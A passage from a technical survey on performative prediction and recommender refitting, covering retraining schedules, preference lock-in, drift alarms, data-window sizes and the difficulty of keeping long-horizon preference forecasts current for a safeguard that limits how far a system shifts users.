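A recommender or chatbot chooses actions over time, and people may change how they react to those actions. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory to this case. The policy acts in an environment made up of its users. Their transition law and the rewards they generate in each round depend on the current policy and on the previous round's law and rewards. Of these theories, this one is the closest to a preference dynamics model whose users drift, because the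 rule by which people respond changes.

The researchers compare three schedules. The first re-optimises the policy every round. The second keeps a policy for several rounds, then re-optimises it using only the last round's data. The third, which the researchers propose, also waits several rounds but pools the data from all of them, giving recent rounds more weight. With three rounds and the weighting used in the main experiments, the rounds get 30%, 33% and 37% of the weight, from oldest to newest.

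| | Every round | Wait, use the last round | Wait, pool the rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refits needed | Most | Fewer | About as many as with the last round only |
| Penalty needed | Grows with users' dependence on their own past | Grows with users' response to the policy | Same as with the last round only |
| Data needed per round | Most | Less | Least, if users change slowly |
| Old data must cover the new policy's situations | For one round | For every round of the wait | For every round of the wait |

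Waiting is the better choice when people have strong habits but react weakly to any single policy (second row), and it can save a lot of data. If users' behaviour is 0.9 on the researchers' scale of dependence on the past, where 1 is the upper limit, the bound for refitting every round contains a factor of 10,000 that the bound for waiting does not. These are worst-case bounds, so the real difference may be much smaller.

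The theorems for all three schedules assume that there are finitely many user states and actions, and that a small change in the policy or in past behaviour has a limited effect on the next round. They also require a penalty that makes the policy spread its choices more evenly. In the theorem for refitting every round, the main term of this penalty is about a billion for 100 states and a discount factor (the weight given to future rewards) of 0.9. A penalty that large would outweigh the rewards and leave a policy that hardly favours any action. The main experiments used a penalty of 0.1, so the theorems do not explain why those experiments worked.

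The experiments used a small grid world in which one program proposed moves for a character and a second program, standing in for the users, could override them. After each new policy, the second program shifted its behaviour part of the way towards its best response. Over 20 trials, the pooled schedule settled fastest, both when the second program shifted halfway each round and when it shifted only 15% of the way.

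Waiting slowed progress in Brown and colleagues' simulation, but here the schedule that waited and pooled its data was faster than refitting every round, probably because each of its refits used three rounds of data and so had less noise. However, the researchers measured the distance from each policy to the average of the last ten in the same run, which shows how quickly the run settled but not whether it settled on a good policy.

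### Users who also change for other reasons

Elections, holidays and rival products change people too, and newcomers arrive who have never met the system. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, describe the data in each round as a mixture. A share α comes from a source that the model does not affect, and the rest responds to the model as before. In the one-number case, with *p* as the outside average,

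*m*′ = (1 − α)(*a* + *em*) + α*p*

Each refit now multiplies the distance to the stable point by (1 − α)*e*. If *e* = 1.2 and a quarter of the data comes from people the system does not influence (α = 0.25), that factor is 0.9, so refitting converges where it would otherwise diverge.

However, the stable point moves whenever *p* does, and refitting can at best follow it. Suppose the stable point rises by 0.01 per round. If each refit closes half the distance to it, the deployed forecast ends up trailing by 0.02. If each refit closes only a tenth, the forecast trails by 0.10, which is as large as the stable forecast in the earlier table. Lee and Zrnic prove more generally that the total excess error from refitting is at most proportional to the initial distance to the stable point plus the total distance that point travels, with a multiplier that is larger when refitting converges more slowly.

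The tests of both effects used simulated borrowers, with features drawn from a normal distribution fitted to 1,500 real credit records. When the outside data jumped at random in every round, refitting did better if the outside share faded quickly. When the outside data stayed fixed, refitting did better if that share remained large. Real outside changes probably fall between these extremes, and refitting handles the unpredictable ones badly.

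### Stability without assumptions about users

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) removes every condition on how people respond, so users may react strongly, abruptly or on the basis of all past versions. In exchange, the company has to give up on finding a single stable model. In one form of the method, it refits on the entire history of data instead of the latest round, then serves each user a version picked at random from all those it has fitted. The paper proves that this mixture becomes stable, meaning that no single model would have had a noticeably lower average error on the data the mixture produced.

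The randomness is there because a single stable model may not exist, as the example with the fixed limit showed. Farina and Perdomo also cite a proof that even where one exists, finding it can be as hard as solving a class of problems, including finding equilibria in games, for which no fast general method is known.

That example also shows how little this kind of stability guarantees. Suppose the forecast starts at 0.05 and is refitted to the whole history after each round. The refits give 0.15, 0.10, 0.117, 0.10, 0.11 and so on, approaching 0.10, as the content is alternately allowed and blocked. In the long run, no fixed forecast would have had a lower average error, so the mixture is stable. But the forecast is wrong by about 0.05 in every round, and whenever the content is allowed, people shift by 0.15, well above the safeguard's intended limit.

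### Preferences that lock in

If users' preferences move towards whatever the system offers, there can be many stable points. Suppose a feed shows only the topic that its model predicts a person will like more, and people come to like what they see. Someone who slightly prefers travel to cooking will end up with a travel feed and a strong taste for travel. If the model had first estimated that they preferred cooking, the same person could have ended up with a cooking feed and an equally strong taste for cooking. Refitting would confirm the model's prediction in both cases.

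In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) analyse this loop for programs that generate images or text. In each round, the program offers several outputs, users pick the ones they prefer, and the company trains the next version on those picks. Users' preferences then move a little towards the new version's average output. The researchers prove that if the training data contain only users' picks, every possible item has its own equilibrium in which the program produces only that item and users prefer its features. If no two items look the same to users, any item with a big enough head start takes over.

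A later experiment ran for 20 rounds with a real image generator and simulated users. When the users started out preferring airplanes, the share of airplanes rose from about 10% to over 95%. When they started out preferring cats, cats came to dominate. When 90% of each training set consisted of ordinary photographs from a fixed collection, the mix of images stayed close to even whichever preference the users started with.

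The experiment is better evidence of how the program responds to users than of how users respond to the program. The simulated users completely preferred airplanes from the first round, and their preferences moved only 1% of the way towards the program's output each time, so the program mostly collapsed onto a preference the users already had. Wei and colleagues report that faster-moving preferences led to the same kind of lock-in, but they chose the speed themselves rather than basing it on data from people.

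Their proof also guarantees a single equilibrium only under much stricter conditions than the experiment's. With the settings they used, users' picks must make up less than one part in ten billion of the training data. The experiment worked with 10%, so the real threshold must be much higher, but it can't be calculated from the theory. In another run, with half picks and half photographs, the shares of four kinds of image each fell to between 6% and 8%, although the researchers wanted to keep each above 8%.

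For a preference dynamics model, the equivalent of the fixed photographs would be data from people the system has not influenced. Such people become harder to find as AI products spread, which was also the problem with the baseline for a penalty.

### Why a stable model can still be unsafe

A company can easily check whether a model has reached a stable point by refitting it on data collected while it is deployed and seeing whether anything changes (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*). But this check compares the model with users as they are under the current system, so the model would pass even if the system had produced the preferences that the model fits.

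Let *m* now be the forecast of users' interest in politics. A higher forecast leads the recommender to show more politics, which raises the interest. Suppose that interest would be *a* = 0.12 without this influence and that *e* = 0.6. Refitting converges to a forecast of 0.12/0.4 = 0.30, which exactly matches users' actual interest. But 0.18 of that interest exists only because of the recommender. The stable point satisfies *m* = *a* + *em*, so when *a* and *e* are positive, the share of the interest that the recommender produced is always *e*. Refitting converges for any such *e* below 1, including *e* = 0.9, where the recommender has produced 90% of the interest it predicts.

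A penalty measured from people's present preferences would be zero here, because the current policy no longer changes those preferences. If badly served users have left along the way, the stable model describes only those who remained.

Convergence also makes the data less varied. While versions of the system still differ, the log records how people respond to several policies. Once refitting settles, every new record comes from the same policy. As Lucas's argument implies, forecasts for other policies, including one that leaves people alone, then rest on increasingly old evidence. The company's safeguard needs these forecasts, and they may go out of date even while the forecasts the company can check keep matching the data.

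The early refits can be used to calculate both *e* and the uninfluenced interest, which the stable point alone does not allow. Hardt shows that three successive versions are enough to calculate *e* if the response is linear and constant. In this example, their values might be 0.120, 0.192 and 0.235. Dividing the second change by the first gives *e* (0.043/0.072 = 0.6), and subtracting 0.6 × 0.120 from 0.192 gives the uninfluenced interest of 0.12. The company would not need a group of people who had never used the recommender to measure that interest.

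The calculation fails if users also change for other reasons. Suppose an election raises the uninfluenced interest to 0.15 between the two refits. The third version is then 0.265, and the same arithmetic gives *e* = 1.02 and an uninfluenced interest of 0.07. Both values are badly wrong, and the company would conclude that refitting could never settle.

Deploying two versions to random halves of the users at the same time avoids this, because the election affects both halves equally. Lee and Zrnic propose such a split for a different purpose, to find the version with the lowest error. If the two versions forecast 0.20 and 0.30, and interest settles at 0.27 in one half and 0.33 in the other, then *e* is 0.06/0.10 = 0.6 and the uninfluenced interest is 0.27 − 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.15. The test has to last until users finish adjusting, and it assumes the two halves don't influence each other.

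## How often should the model be refit?

Each refit requires new data, computing and pre-release checks, but forecasts get worse between refits. The best interval balances this work against the loss of accuracy. The calculation below assumes that each refit makes the model fully current, which is roughly true for predicting clicks but not for forecasting how people will change over several months.

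### Balancing the two costs

Suppose a refit costs *c*. The weekly loss from staleness starts at zero after each refit and grows by *a* every week. If the company refits every *n* weeks, the loss climbs from 0 to *an*, so it averages *an*/2, and the refit itself adds *c*/*n* per week:

average weekly cost = *c*/*n* + *an*/2

The total is lowest when the two terms are equal, which gives

best interval = √(2*c*/*a*)

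With *c* = 50 and *a* = 1, the best interval is 10 weeks.

| Weeks between refits | Refitting, per week | Staleness, per week | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.5 | 50.5 |
| 5 | 10 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 20 | 2.5 | 10 | 12.5 |

An interval half or twice as long as the best one costs only 25% more, so a company can manage with a rough estimate of *a*. If users start changing four times as fast, the best interval halves.

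The loss may also grow faster than this. If users' sensitivity moves away from the fitted value at a constant speed, the forecast error grows in proportion to time and the squared error grows with the square of time. If the weekly loss is *qt*², where *t* is the number of weeks since the last refit, it averages *qn*²/3, and the best interval is the cube root of 3*c*/(2*q*). With *q* = 0.1, the loss reaches 10 in the tenth week, as before, and the best interval is about 9 weeks. Refitting too rarely is now worse than refitting too often. Compared with the best schedule, refitting half as often costs 67% more, and refitting twice as often costs 42% more.

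The best refit interval varies with the dataset and the type of forecast. *On the retraining frequency of global models in retail demand forecasting* (2025) reports that, for single-number forecasts of shop sales, the best interval was three to four weeks on one dataset and eight to ten on another. For forecasts that gave a range of outcomes, it was about two weeks on the first dataset and four on the second. A safeguard that has to catch unusually strong influence also needs to predict a range, so it may need refitting more often than a forecast of the average.

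### Schedules, alarms and forecasts of cost

The formula assumes that *a* is steady, but users may hardly change for months and then change quickly. Many companies therefore use a drift alarm, a program that triggers a refit when it finds a statistically significant change in the data or in the model's errors. An alarm doesn't account for what a refit costs or whether the change matters for the model's current use.

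*Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, 2023) gives the example of an estate agent whose customers ask only about mansions. If the prices of studio flats change, refitting the model won't help those customers. The paper's method, CARA, estimates staleness from the model's mistakes on new data that resembles the current questions. It subtracts the mistakes the model would make on similar questions in its training data, because a refit can't help if the questions have only become harder. The operator states how many wrong predictions a refit is worth. CARA then searches past data for the rule with the lowest total of wrong predictions, counting each refit as that many. The rule can be a threshold on current staleness, a threshold on total staleness since the last refit, or a fixed interval.

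The table compares the first of these rules with two common alarms, ADWIN and DDM. The figures are averages over a range of refit costs.

| Data | CARA | ADWIN | DDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity prices | 2.4 refits, 68% accurate | 20.0 refits, 72% | 11.6 refits, 73% |
| Flight delays | 27.7 refits, 60% | 24.0 refits, 62% | 10.6 refits, 60% |
| Forest types | 16.6 refits, 66% | 43.2 refits, 80% | 26.0 refits, 76% |

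CARA usually refitted less often than the alarms and was no more accurate, but its total cost was lower. Its cost was 6% to 26% above that of the best possible schedule, compared with 57% to 286% for the alarms. This comparison favours CARA, because Mahadevan and Mathioudakis calculated cost from the same staleness estimate that CARA is tuned to minimise. On the flight data, a fixed interval chosen from past data did slightly better than the threshold.

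Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, forecast performance instead. They record how accurate each past model was on each later batch of data, then fit a simple regression to predict the accuracy of the current model and future ones. At each step, the method compares the total future cost of refitting with that of keeping the old model. Because the forecasts are uncertain, it uses a pessimistic estimate of each cost, one that the actual cost should stay below 95% of the time.

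They express a refit's cost, α, as a share of one period's predictions, so at α = 0.9 a refit costs as much as getting 90% of them wrong. A refit that cuts the error rate from 35% to 20% saves 0.15 per period, which adds up to more than its cost over eight periods (1.2) but not over five (0.75). They also prove an upper limit on the number of refits. If *L* is the most that training on one more period's data can change the error rate, the best schedule over *T* periods has at most *T* − √(α/*L*) refits. With *T* = 8, α = 0.9 and *L* = 0.01, the limit is below zero, so the company should keep its model.

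The method had the lowest combined cost on six of seven datasets, and CARA narrowly beat it on the seventh, though several of the margins were tiny. On electricity prices with a low refit cost (α = 0.1), the method refitted 2.5 times on average and reached 75% accuracy, while CARA's threshold rule reached 66%. A schedule chosen with perfect knowledge of the future refitted 5.6 times and reached 83%, so even the better method refitted too rarely.

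Refitting on a simple schedule can also work better than waiting for an alarm. In *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) gave each method the same limited number of refits and measured accuracy after the data changed. These results are from simulated data, with a model that stayed fixed between refits.

| | Sudden change | Gradual change | Recurring change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
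| Refit when errors pass a threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN alarm | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never refit | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

Random fluctuations before the change triggered about 70% of the error threshold's refits, which were wasted. ADWIN refit too rarely under gradual change, because slowly rising errors never produce the sharp contrast it is designed to detect. The schedule's disadvantage under recurring change could be due to chance. *When to Retrain* also describes a fraud dataset in which 190 of 428 input variables had shifted without any consistent loss of accuracy, so an alarm based on input shifts would have triggered unnecessary refits.

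Alarms are also sensitive to their settings. *The Window Dilemma* (2026) points out that fast drift needs a short comparison window and slow drift a long one, and that with most detectors the user has to choose the length. Habituation and growing reliance are probably gradual, which favours refitting on a schedule over waiting for an alarm.

The interval between refits should be longer than a refit takes. In Dasari's simulation, a refit that took 520 steps on a 500-step schedule blocked the next one, so only 10 of the 20 budgeted refits ran. When a simple linear model instead learned a little from every new observation, full refits made no practical difference. That result depends on the model receiving the right answer immediately after each prediction, which is impossible when forecasting what someone will want in six months.

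### How fast deployed models go out of date

Companies refit their click predictors far more often than every ten weeks. In *X-split Argus*, Ploshkin, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) measured how fast a fixed model in an advertising system declined when it still received up-to-date histories of each user's clicks. Its advantage over the existing system started at about 0.8% and shrank by roughly 0.05 percentage points a day. At that pace it would disappear in about 16 days, although they tested delays of only up to four days. They now update the model every day on the latest three days of data. By the square-root formula, a daily refit is best when the expense of one refit equals the loss from being 0.025 percentage points less accurate for one day.

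In *Long-History User Transformers for Real-Time Ad Ranking*, Ovchinnikov, Smirnov and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of using an old model and an old summary of the user at the Russian company Yandex. A six-month-old model lost 3.40 points on their measure of improvement, and a five-day-old summary lost 0.38. They conclude that refitting the model matters much more than refreshing the summaries, but the model they tested was much older than the summary. If both declined steadily, the summary lost about 0.08 points a day and the model about 0.02, so the summary went out of date about four times as fast. Yandex recomputes a user's summary whenever the user clicks an ad, and once a week for everyone else.

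Other companies have similar schedules. The streaming service Tubi retrains its ranking model daily on recent interactions, according to *TubiFM* (2026). Netflix runs large refits on a long stretch of history and makes small daily updates in between, according to *GenPage* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026). The daily updates mix the latest day's data with a sample of older data so that the model doesn't lose what it learned earlier.

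Delaying updates can make a model less accurate. In *TBGRecall* (2025), an online shop's model found the right products 29.76% of the time when updated daily, compared with 23.76% under ordinary training, which was so slow that the model was ten days behind. *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (2025) reports that skipping updates for an hour reduced a standard ranking score by 0.19% to 2.24%, relative to updating every ten minutes.

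But newer data can also make a model worse. *Trinity* (2026) describes a recommender for new users, whose behaviour is so erratic that a day's data can be misleading. Its operators adopt an update only if it ranks items better and predicts the number of clicks about as accurately as before.

Assistants can change even faster than recommenders. Cursor releases a new version of its coding assistant as often as every five hours, according to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. It trains each version on how users responded to the last one, such as whether they kept the suggested code. Cursor prefers this to training on simulated users because a person is much harder to simulate than a computer. The method works because most users react within an hour, but Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to slow down as the assistant takes on longer tasks.

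These figures are all for other kinds of models, and no company appears to have published how fast a preference dynamics model goes out of date. The ad and streaming models predict what people will click next, and Cursor refits the assistant itself. A preference dynamics model may go out of date at a different rate, because a click predictor also goes out of date when new advertisements or films appear, even if users stay the same.

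The closest evidence comes from *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), in which researchers fitted a model to each person's moral judgements in one session and tested it on later sessions. In three of four settings, the models' errors grew over time for some participants. The models predicted what each person preferred but not how preferences respond to an AI system, so the study doesn't show how fast that response changes.

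### How much old data to use

Each refit also requires deciding how far back the data should go. A few recent weeks of data give a noisy estimate, while a long history includes outdated information about people.

Suppose a company estimates the average weekly shift in users' interest from the last *w* weeks of data. It measures *N* people each week, and their individual shifts have a standard deviation of *s*. The true average moves by *v* per week. An average over *Nw* people has a variance of *s*²/(*Nw*). The data are *w*/2 weeks old on average, so the estimate trails the truth by *vw*/2. Adding the variance to the square of that lag gives

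mean squared error = *s*²/(*Nw*) + *v*²*w*²/4

This is lowest when

*w*³ = 2*s*²/(*Nv*²)

For example, let *N* = 80, *s* = 0.20 and *v* = 0.001. Then *w*³ = 0.08/0.00008 = 1,000, so the best window is 10 weeks.

| Window | Typical error from noise | Lag behind the truth | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 0.016 | 0.001 | 0.016 |
| 10 weeks | 0.007 | 0.005 | 0.009 |
| 40 weeks | 0.004 | 0.020 | 0.020 |

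With a thousand times as many people, the best window would be one week. This helps explain why an advertising system can learn from three days of clicks. A company that surveys a few dozen people a week about their preferences needs months of data, even if those preferences change at the same rate as those of the advertising system's users.

Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, describe the same cube-root rule for a wide class of models, with a measure of the model's flexibility in place of *s*². A model eight times as flexible by that measure needs a window twice as long, which is a disadvantage for the large neural networks that forecast preferences.

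The rule requires *v*, which a company rarely knows. Mazzetto and Upfal's method avoids this by starting with the newest observation and repeatedly doubling the window. At each step it compares the estimates from the current and doubled windows. If they differ by more than noise alone could cause, users have probably changed, and the method stops at the current window. Mazzetto and Upfal prove that the resulting error is within a constant factor of what the best window would guarantee. *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* (2025) uses a related idea to choose between forecasting models, picking the window with the smallest sum of estimated noise and estimated error from stale data.

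Mazzetto and Upfal's proof assumes that observations are independent, but repeated records of the same user are not. Their method also requires calculating the largest disagreement between two windows across all the models under consideration. They show how to do this for simple classifiers and linear regression, but not for a transformer trained on users' histories.

### Why frequent refits can't keep long forecasts current

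To learn how people change over six months, a company has to watch them for six months. The newest complete record started 26 weeks ago, so the behaviour in it is 13 weeks old on average, however recently the company refitted the model. The cost formula becomes

average weekly cost = *c*/*n* + *a*(13 + *n*/2)

The best interval is still 10 weeks when *c* = 50 and *a* = 1, because the extra term doesn't depend on *n*. But the term adds a loss of 13 to the weekly cost, raising it from 10 to 23, and that loss would remain even if refits were free. Refitting every week instead of every 10 weeks would reduce the loss from staleness only from 18 to 13.5, while raising the cost of refitting from 5 to 50.

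After a sudden change, such as the release of a new chatbot, the company must wait 26 weeks for a six-month record that contains only the new behaviour. Eight weeks after the release, the newest record still contains 18 weeks of people using the old version. If the company releases new versions more than twice a year, it may never have a complete record for a single version. At Cursor's fastest release pace, a six-month record would cover about 870 versions.

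One shortcut is to learn how preferences change over a short period and apply that change repeatedly, as Carroll and colleagues' method does in its simulations. This works if people respond in week 20 as they did in week 2. Suppose they don't, and the company has only four weeks of data after a release. In the table, sensitivity (*b*) is the fraction by which the distance between a person's preferences and the content shrinks each week.

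| | Sensitivity, weeks 1–4 | Sensitivity, weeks 5–26 | Forecast share of the distance closed by week 26 | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People habituate | 0.10 | 0.02 | 94% | 58% |
| People come to rely on the system | 0.02 | 0.10 | 41% | 91% |

A model refit at week 4 matches the first month perfectly in both cases but forecasts the sixth month poorly. In the second row, it predicts less than half of the influence that occurs.

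Earlier experience can help if changes follow a known curve, as they did in Google's advertising experiments. If people had always completed 30% of their response within four weeks, a company that saw a shift of 0.03 by then could predict a final shift of 0.10. Nobody has shown that reliance on a chatbot follows such a regular curve. A company could also give a random group the new version early, but the head start would last only as long as the company is willing to delay the release for everyone else.

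The delay also weakens alarms based on forecast errors. The company has to wait six months to check a six-month forecast, so by the time the errors trigger a refit, the safeguard may have relied on bad forecasts for half a year. Short forecasts reveal some problems sooner, though in the table's second row a one-week forecast would look perfect throughout the first month.

### Matching the remedy to the change

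The company can correct for composition drift by reweighting its existing estimates to the current mix of users, without having to learn new behaviour as it must for within-user drift. It already knows the current mix, so this correction avoids the six-month delay.

Machine learning researchers make a similar distinction between covariate drift, a change in which cases a model receives, and concept drift, a change in the relation between a case and its outcome. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis use these terms for data in general. Composition drift is covariate drift if the model's inputs reveal which kind of user someone is. If they don't, it looks like concept drift, because the same inputs start to lead to different outcomes on average.

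Treating composition drift as a change in behaviour discards usable data. Suppose the overall average moves by 0.002 a week only because the mix of groups is changing. With the same *N* and *s* as before, the window formula gives a best window of about six weeks for the overall average, with a typical error of 0.011. But *v* is zero within each group, so no record is too old to use. If the company estimates each group's response from 100 weeks of data and reweights, the error falls to roughly 0.002, as long as no important group is rare in the data.

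| What has changed | Evidence | Remedy | Old data |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mix of users | Group sizes differ, but each group responds as forecast | Reweight the groups | Keep all of it |
| How users respond | A group's preferences move more or less than forecast | Re-estimate that group's transition law | Give recent data more weight |
| How preferences lead to choices | Clicks change, but people say they want the same things | Refit the choice model | Keep the records of stated preferences |

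A small test can show which remedy to use. If individual shifts have a standard deviation of 0.20, measuring 400 people from one group gives their average shift with a standard error of 0.01. That is precise enough to detect a fall from 0.10 to 0.05, but not from 0.10 to 0.09. A company could update the group sizes every week and run this test every month, re-estimating a transition law only when the test finds a difference. The test covers only short-term responses, so it can't replace the six-month records.

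Some changes happen on a known date, such as the release of a new model, a page redesign or a price rise. The company can run the test right after these changes instead of waiting for the next scheduled one. Even settled habits can change at these times, as they did when people moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

Even then, the company shouldn't always discard its old estimate at once. Suppose a release changes the average weekly shift by *J*. The old estimate is now wrong by *J*, while an estimate from *k* weeks of new data has a variance of *s*²/(*Nk*). Ignoring the old estimate's own noise, the new data become more accurate after

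*k* = *s*²/(*NJ*²) weeks

With 80 people a week and *s* = 0.20, this takes five weeks if *J* is 0.01 but less than two days if *J* is 0.05.

For the six-month forecast, the company has to wait much longer. In the meantime, it could calculate its penalty from the highest sensitivity consistent with the early data. Suppose those data fit any value between 0.05 and 0.15. If a policy may close at most half of the gap, as in the earlier example, the limit is four exposures at 0.15 and 13 at 0.05. A limit of four would withhold some harmless content for a few months. It would also protect users who are more sensitive than average, but not those whose sensitivity later rises above 0.15 as they come to rely on the system.
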